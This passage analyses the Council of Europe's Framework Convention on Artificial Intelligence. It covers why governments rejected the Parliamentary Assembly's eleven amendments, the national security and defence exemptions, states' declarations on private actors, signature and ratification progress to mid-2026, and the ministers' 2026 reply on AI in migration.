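After the treaty's adoption, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law wrote in EDRi's *Council of Europe approves AI Convention, but not many reasons to celebrate* (2024) that the security exemption was one of the main flaws. It thought the amendments from the Assembly's committee could have significantly improved the text.

### National defence

The Assembly also wanted to delete Article 3.4, under which "matters relating to national defence" fall outside the treaty. Its proposed Article 3.2 would have covered both defence and national security. Unlike the national security exclusion, Article 3.4 does not mention human rights, although the Explanatory Report notes that international law still applies to military AI.

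The governments had a stronger legal basis for this exclusion because they took its wording from the Council of Europe's Statute, which puts national defence outside the organisation's scope. Ævarsdóttir acknowledged this, but argued that human rights treaties, including the European Convention on Human Rights, still cover military activities that interfere with rights. They do, but this doesn't settle whether the Council of Europe can write new rules on military AI. The Assembly's request on this point was the harder of its two on Article 3 to defend, partly because in 2023 it had preferred to leave autonomous weapons to UN talks if these succeeded.

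### An intelligence service and a shopping centre

Suppose a company sells the same facial recognition system to an intelligence service and a shopping centre. The intelligence service connects it to the cameras in a railway station to look for suspected foreign agents. The shopping centre uses it to spot people it has barred for shoplifting.

Under the adopted text, the government does not have to apply the treaty to the intelligence service's search, so it need not assess the system's risks under Article 16, consider a ban, or mention the system in its report to the other Parties. Its existing human rights obligations still apply. If the service also lets the police search the footage for pickpockets, the treaty covers that use, because its scope includes ordinary law enforcement and the non-security uses of a "dual use" system.

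Under the Assembly's text, the treaty would apply to the station cameras from the start. The government could restrict the treaty's application only if the scanning was necessary to protect national security. That is plausible for a short search for a few known agents, but much less so for a permanent scan of every passenger. If the government failed that test, it would have to meet every duty in the treaty, including the Assembly's stronger duty on bans. If it passed, it could reasonably drop any duty that would alert the agents, but the amendment would not clearly stop it from dropping the others.

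How the treaty applies to the shopping centre depends on what the government has declared. If the government has chosen full application, it needs measures on transparency, complaints and risk management that cover the centre, and it must consider a ban if it finds this use incompatible with human rights. If it has chosen "other appropriate measures", a code of conduct for shops might be enough, provided the code deals with the risks and the government meets its other human rights obligations. If the centre runs the cameras on behalf of the police, Article 3.1.a brings them under the whole treaty, whatever the government has declared.

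The Assembly's amendments to Article 3 would not have affected the shopping centre. Its customers would have benefited only if their government had followed the Assembly's call on declarations.

### The declarations since 2024

In the most far-reaching declaration so far, the European Union undertakes to apply Chapters II to VI of the treaty to private actors "through the implementation of" the AI Act, and adds that other EU law may contribute. The European Commission proposed the text in June 2025, and the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the conclusion, on behalf of the European Union* (2025) contains an almost identical version from July. The EU submitted the declaration when it ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026, according to the Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*.

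This largely meets the Assembly's call. In its *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), the European Commission argued that only the EU itself should become a Party, so one declaration would serve for all its member states. But the EU has tied its promise to an existing law. The declaration covers companies that sell, supply or use AI systems "in the European Union", while the treaty covers a system's whole life cycle, from design to retirement. Read literally, the declaration does not cover a European company that builds a surveillance system solely for customers abroad.

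As the Assembly had asked, Norway declared when it signed the treaty on 5 September 2024 that it would apply Chapters II to VI to private actors, without tying this to any particular law.

Ukraine, also a member state, chose the other option. When it signed in May 2025, it declared that it would "take other appropriate measures" but did not specify any. The rest of the quoted sentence mostly repeats the wording of Article 3.1.b. A Ukrainian company or its customers could not learn from this what rules to expect, which supports the Assembly's complaint about legal certainty. Ukraine can still change its declaration.

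By the end of June 2026, the other 18 signatories, including the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan and Switzerland, had made no declaration on private actors. Albania, which signed on 15 June, made none either, according to a later entry on Overheid.nl. These states have not necessarily rejected the Assembly's call, since a state may wait until it ratifies to make a declaration.

None of these declarations affects the exemption for national security. The AI Act also excludes systems used exclusively for national security or military purposes, and EU law leaves national security to the member states. The European Commission therefore proposed that its representatives refrain from "discussing or taking any position on" AI for national security in the Conference of the Parties. If the EU follows this proposal, other Parties will have to initiate any examination there of how governments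 use the exemption.

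## How the governments answered and why

The Ministers' Deputies approved the treaty on 30 April 2024, twelve days after the Assembly's vote. According to the Council of Europe's *133rd Session of the Committee of Ministers* (2024), the annotated agenda for the ministers' meeting in May, the Deputies also "took note with appreciation" of Opinion 303. The agenda does not explain why they left out the amendments.

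The ministers adopted the treaty on 17 May without debate, before the national speeches began. According to the Council of Europe's *Minutes of the sitting held at the Palais de l'Europe, Strasbourg* (2024), the chair, Dominique Hasler of Liechtenstein, asked whether any delegation had comments on the agenda. None did, so she declared the agenda and its attached decisions adopted, including the treaty. The speakers then had three minutes each, and many spent most of that time on Russia's war against Ukraine.

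Many speakers welcomed the treaty, but none mentioned the Assembly's opinion on it. On AI, the Assembly's president, Theodoros Rousopoulos, said only that it must be used "as an instrument and not as a weapon". He also reminded the ministers that the Assembly supported Kosovo's application to join the organisation. North Macedonia and Albania cited the Assembly's position on Kosovo with approval, while Serbia attacked it. So ministers do argue about the Assembly's opinions when they care about the subject. The president can use the session to press those opinions, but he chose not to press the one on the AI treaty.

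The only complaint about the treaty came from Gerhard Ermischer, president of the Conference of international NGOs. He listed it among several projects that began with a strong commitment and were then "watered down considerably during the drafting process".

The governments do not appear to have published their reasons for rejecting the amendments anywhere else. The procedure did not require them to, since they only had to wait for the Assembly's opinion.

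### The eleven amendments and the adopted articles

The table compares the subjects of the Assembly's amendments with the treaty as adopted.

| Subject of the amendment | What the adopted treaty provides |
|---|---|
| National security (Article 3.2) | The exemption stays |
| National defence (Article 3.4) | The exclusion stays |
| Free elections | Article 5.2 protects "democratic processes" and public debate, without naming elections |
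| Health and the environment (two amendments) | The preamble encourages states to consider both; Article 19 lists environmental implications among the subjects for public consultation |
| Judicial review | Article 14 requires "accessible and effective remedies" and a way to complain to "competent authorities", without naming courts |
| Human review | Article 15 requires "effective procedural guarantees", without naming review by a person |
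| Bans (Article 16.4) | The duty to "assess the need" for a ban stays |
| Whistle-blowers | No article mentions them |
| Powers of oversight bodies | Article 26 requires independent oversight with the necessary powers, without listing them |
| Role of parliaments | Parties report to the Conference of the Parties, which consists of their own representatives |

Eight of the eleven concern neither bans nor scope, and they vary a lot in importance. Leaving out elections makes little difference, because almost anyone would read "democratic processes" to include them. Naming elections would mainly have stopped a government from arguing otherwise.

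The two amendments on health and the environment would have changed more. Under Article 16, Parties must manage the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. This duty covers some threats to health, such as a faulty diagnostic system that endangers patients' lives. It covers much less environmental damage, since a data centre can use large amounts of water and electricity without violating anyone's rights. The governments could reasonably have preferred to deal with the environment elsewhere. At the same session they encouraged work on a treaty against environmental crime and a study of further instruments on human rights and the environment.

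Judicial review and human review matter, for example, to someone who loses a housing benefit because of a program's risk score. Under Article 14, she should get enough information to contest the decision, and she can complain to a competent authority, which could be an ombudsman rather than a court. Article 15 provides for procedural safeguards "in accordance with the applicable international and domestic law", so her protection depends largely on the law that already applies in her country. The European Convention on Human Rights already gives people access to a court in many such disputes, and EU data protection law gives them a right to human intervention in many fully automated decisions. The amendments would have helped most in countries without such rules.

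The claimant may also never learn that a program was involved. Digital Watch reports that the Assembly thought the draft should have said more clearly that governments must tell citizens when they use AI in procedures leading to binding decisions. Article 15.2 covers only people who interact with an AI system, and the claimant may have only filled in a paper form.

As a compromise, the Assembly offered to accept a mention of judicial review in the Explanatory Report, which is not binding, instead of a change to the treaty's articles. The Deputies approved the Explanatory Report together with the treaty, but the agenda's summary of their decision does not mention the offer.

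The amendment on whistle-blowers addressed a weakness in the treaty. The treaty relies heavily on risk assessments and documentation, which the organisations that build or run a system will usually produce themselves. If a company hides a bad test result, an employee may be the only person able to reveal it. The powers of oversight bodies matter for a similar reason. A regulator that can demand documents or suspend a system is far more useful than one that can only write reports, and could also have served as one of the "mechanisms" for bans that the Assembly wanted in Article 16.4.

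A role for parliaments was in the Assembly's own interest, but it also had a precedent. The Istanbul Convention, the Council of Europe's 2011 treaty on violence against women, invites national parliaments to help monitor its implementation and the Assembly to review it regularly, but the AI treaty has no equivalent provision.

### A change nobody in the Assembly had requested

The governments did strengthen Article 16 slightly between March and May. In the March draft, measures for managing risk "shall be graduated and differentiated, as appropriate, and should" meet a list of requirements. The adopted text omits "should", so "shall" governs the whole list. Parties' measures must therefore include monitoring and documenting risks. Where appropriate, they must also require testing before a system's first use and consider the views of people whose rights may be affected.

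This may have been only an editorial fix, since "shall" followed by "should" is awkward. Editors also removed an extra "are" from the clause on bans and changed "labor" to "labour" in the preamble. They left a "should" in Article 16.3, on documenting harm. Still, the change makes a recommendation binding and shows that some changes to the March text were still possible.

### The case for leaving the compromise alone

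The best argument for the governments' decision is that adopting the Assembly's amendments in May would have changed the negotiated text without the agreement of the countries the ministers most wanted to attract. The United States, Canada and Japan had taken part in the talks but have no vote in the Committee of Ministers, which represents only the 46 member states. The ministers could have sent the text back to CAI instead, but that would have reopened the dispute over scope, which the negotiators had settled only at the end. Some negotiating states would not accept equal coverage of public authorities and companies, and Ævarsdóttir herself had thought it unrealistic to reopen that compromise.

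The governments' public statements fit this explanation, although none refers to the amendments. In their decisions of 17 May, the ministers recalled the treaty's "global ambition" and asked the Deputies to promote it among non-member states. Hasler said that interest from outside the organisation made the treaty more likely to become an effective global standard. The American representative, Denise Campbell Bauer, spoke of "a shared vision" for AI, and Japan's representative stressed his country's active part in the negotiations, but neither mentioned private companies.

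A treaty for such different countries needs flexible terms, and its preamble allows for "further instruments to address specific issues". The ministers also promised more work "in relevant sectors". On this view, the governments could agree on general duties in 2024, bring in as many states as possible, and add detail later.

This argument is strong on private actors, where the Assembly proposed no amendment, but weaker on national security. The EU had just written a similar exemption into its own AI Act, and its member states guard their control over intelligence services. European governments had their own reasons to keep Article 3.2, whatever the United States wanted. On defence, they could cite the Council of Europe's Statute.

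It also seems unlikely that Japan or the United States would have walked away over a reference to free elections. The governments may have feared that accepting one harmless amendment would invite demands for others, but this did not justify leaving all eleven unanswered, because a page of explanations would not have reopened the negotiations.

### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

If the treaty's terms were made flexible to attract countries from around the world, they have only partly succeeded. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories when Albania signed on 15 June 2026: the EU, 15 Council of Europe member states, and five of the eleven non-member states that had taken part in the negotiations (the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay).

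None of the 27 EU countries has signed separately. Of the 19 other member states, only Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Turkey were missing from Overheid.nl's list in June 2026. In May 2024, Serbia's representative had announced that her country would join "in the nearest future", and Turkey's deputy foreign minister had predicted that the treaty's outreach would make it a global pioneer.

The five signatories from outside the Council of Europe all signed within the treaty's first year, when eucrim counted 16 countries and the EU as signatories. The four countries that signed between then and June 2026 were Bosnia and Herzegovina, Armenia, North Macedonia and Albania, all Council members.

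A signatory must ratify the treaty to be bound by its duties, and by June 2026 only the EU had done so. The European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The EU then ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026, during a ministerial session in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026).

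The treaty enters into force roughly three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. It was not in force in June 2026. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member state. If EU countries stay out, as the European Commission proposed, the three must come from the other 19 member states.

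The delay is not unusual so far. The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime had the same ratification threshold and took from November 2001 to July 2004 to enter into force. The United States, which had helped negotiate it, ratified in 2006.

The non-European negotiators are at different stages of joining the treaty. At a CAI meeting in May 2025, Canada said its internal procedures were under way and supported an early entry into force, according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2025). Israel mentioned internal discussions, and Mexico, which has not signed, described consultations between ministries. The report records no statement on ratification from the United States or Japan, although both wanted to join a workshop on assessing AI risks. The United States signed in September 2024, under President Biden. By June 2026, the Trump administration had neither withdrawn the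 signature nor ratified the treaty.

The governments can fairly claim that the compromise got the United States and Japan to sign, which a treaty with full coverage of companies might not have done. But the treaty does not yet bind any country outside Europe. Only the EU has ratified it, and outside national security the EU needed the flexible terms least, because its own law already regulates companies and bans certain uses of AI.

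### The reply on migration in 2026

The governments also argued that further instruments could supply what the treaty lacked. The Assembly tested this in October 2025 with Recommendation 2300, *Artificial intelligence and migration*, the companion to Resolution 2628. Resolution 2628 called on states to ban certain tools, but the recommendation contained no ban. It asked the Committee of Ministers to guide member states on using AI in migration management through a non-binding recommendation, which could include a code of good practice. The Assembly also wanted "strong and enforceable safeguards" in migration policy, and training for officials, ombudsman institutions and equality bodies.

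The ministers consulted several expert bodies before answering. CAI adopted its comments in early November 2025, according to the Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2025). The Steering Committee for Human Rights (CDDH), an intergovernmental committee, adopted its own later that month. The Council of Europe's *Comments adopted by the CDDH on Recommendation of the Parliamentary Assembly 2300* (2025) refers to a handbook on human rights and AI that the CDDH adopted at the same meeting. The handbook is mainly for officials and policymakers. It covers immigration and border control, with particular attention to privacy, discrimination and the right to an effective remedy.

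The Deputies adopted the Committee of Ministers' reply on 29 April 2026, almost exactly two years after approving the treaty. The reply's description of the handbook repeats the CDDH's comments nearly word for word. The ministers added that the handbook could offer "a concrete contribution and a practical orientation" on transparency, accountability and human rights protection. They neither agreed nor openly refused to prepare a new recommendation. They did support training, "as resources allow".

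The Assembly had asked for a fairly modest instrument, a recommendation from the Committee of Ministers, and was referred to an existing handbook instead. A handbook can help a border official who wants to comply with the law. It is less useful to an asylum seeker whose government does not want to comply, because a recommendation would at least state what the governments had jointly agreed to do.

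The Council of Europe has also continued to work on AI in sectors other than migration. In May 2025 an expert committee was drafting a recommendation on AI and equality, and another body was preparing a report on AI in health care. CAI has been developing HUDERIA, a method for assessing the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In November 2025 it adopted part of the HUDERIA model while recalling its "non-binding and inspirational character". These projects support the claim that more detail would follow, but none creates a binding duty of the kind the Assembly wanted in 2024.

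The ministers also objected that some of Resolution 2628's statements about the treaty's scope and content "were not fully congruent with its wording". They gave no examples, but the resolution's claim that the treaty limits biometric categorisation is an obvious candidate. The CDDH had not raised this criticism in its comments, so it probably came from CAI or the governments themselves.

On the substance, the ministers asked for a case-by-case examination of the Assembly's proposals and warned that these "should not anticipate results of democratic, in particular parliamentary, negotiation processes". The warning is hard to follow, since the Assembly is itself made up of parliamentarians. The ministers presumably meant that each country's own parliament should decide which uses of AI in migration to restrict.

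The governments were right that the Assembly had misdescribed the treaty, but their proposed remedy was less satisfactory. They left the meaning of the treaty's legal terms to recommendations by the future Conference of the Parties. The Conference may also consider amendments, so it could eventually return to the Assembly's 2024 proposals. But it cannot meet until the treaty is in force, and no signatory had ratified the treaty when the ministers referred the Assembly to the Conference in April 2026.
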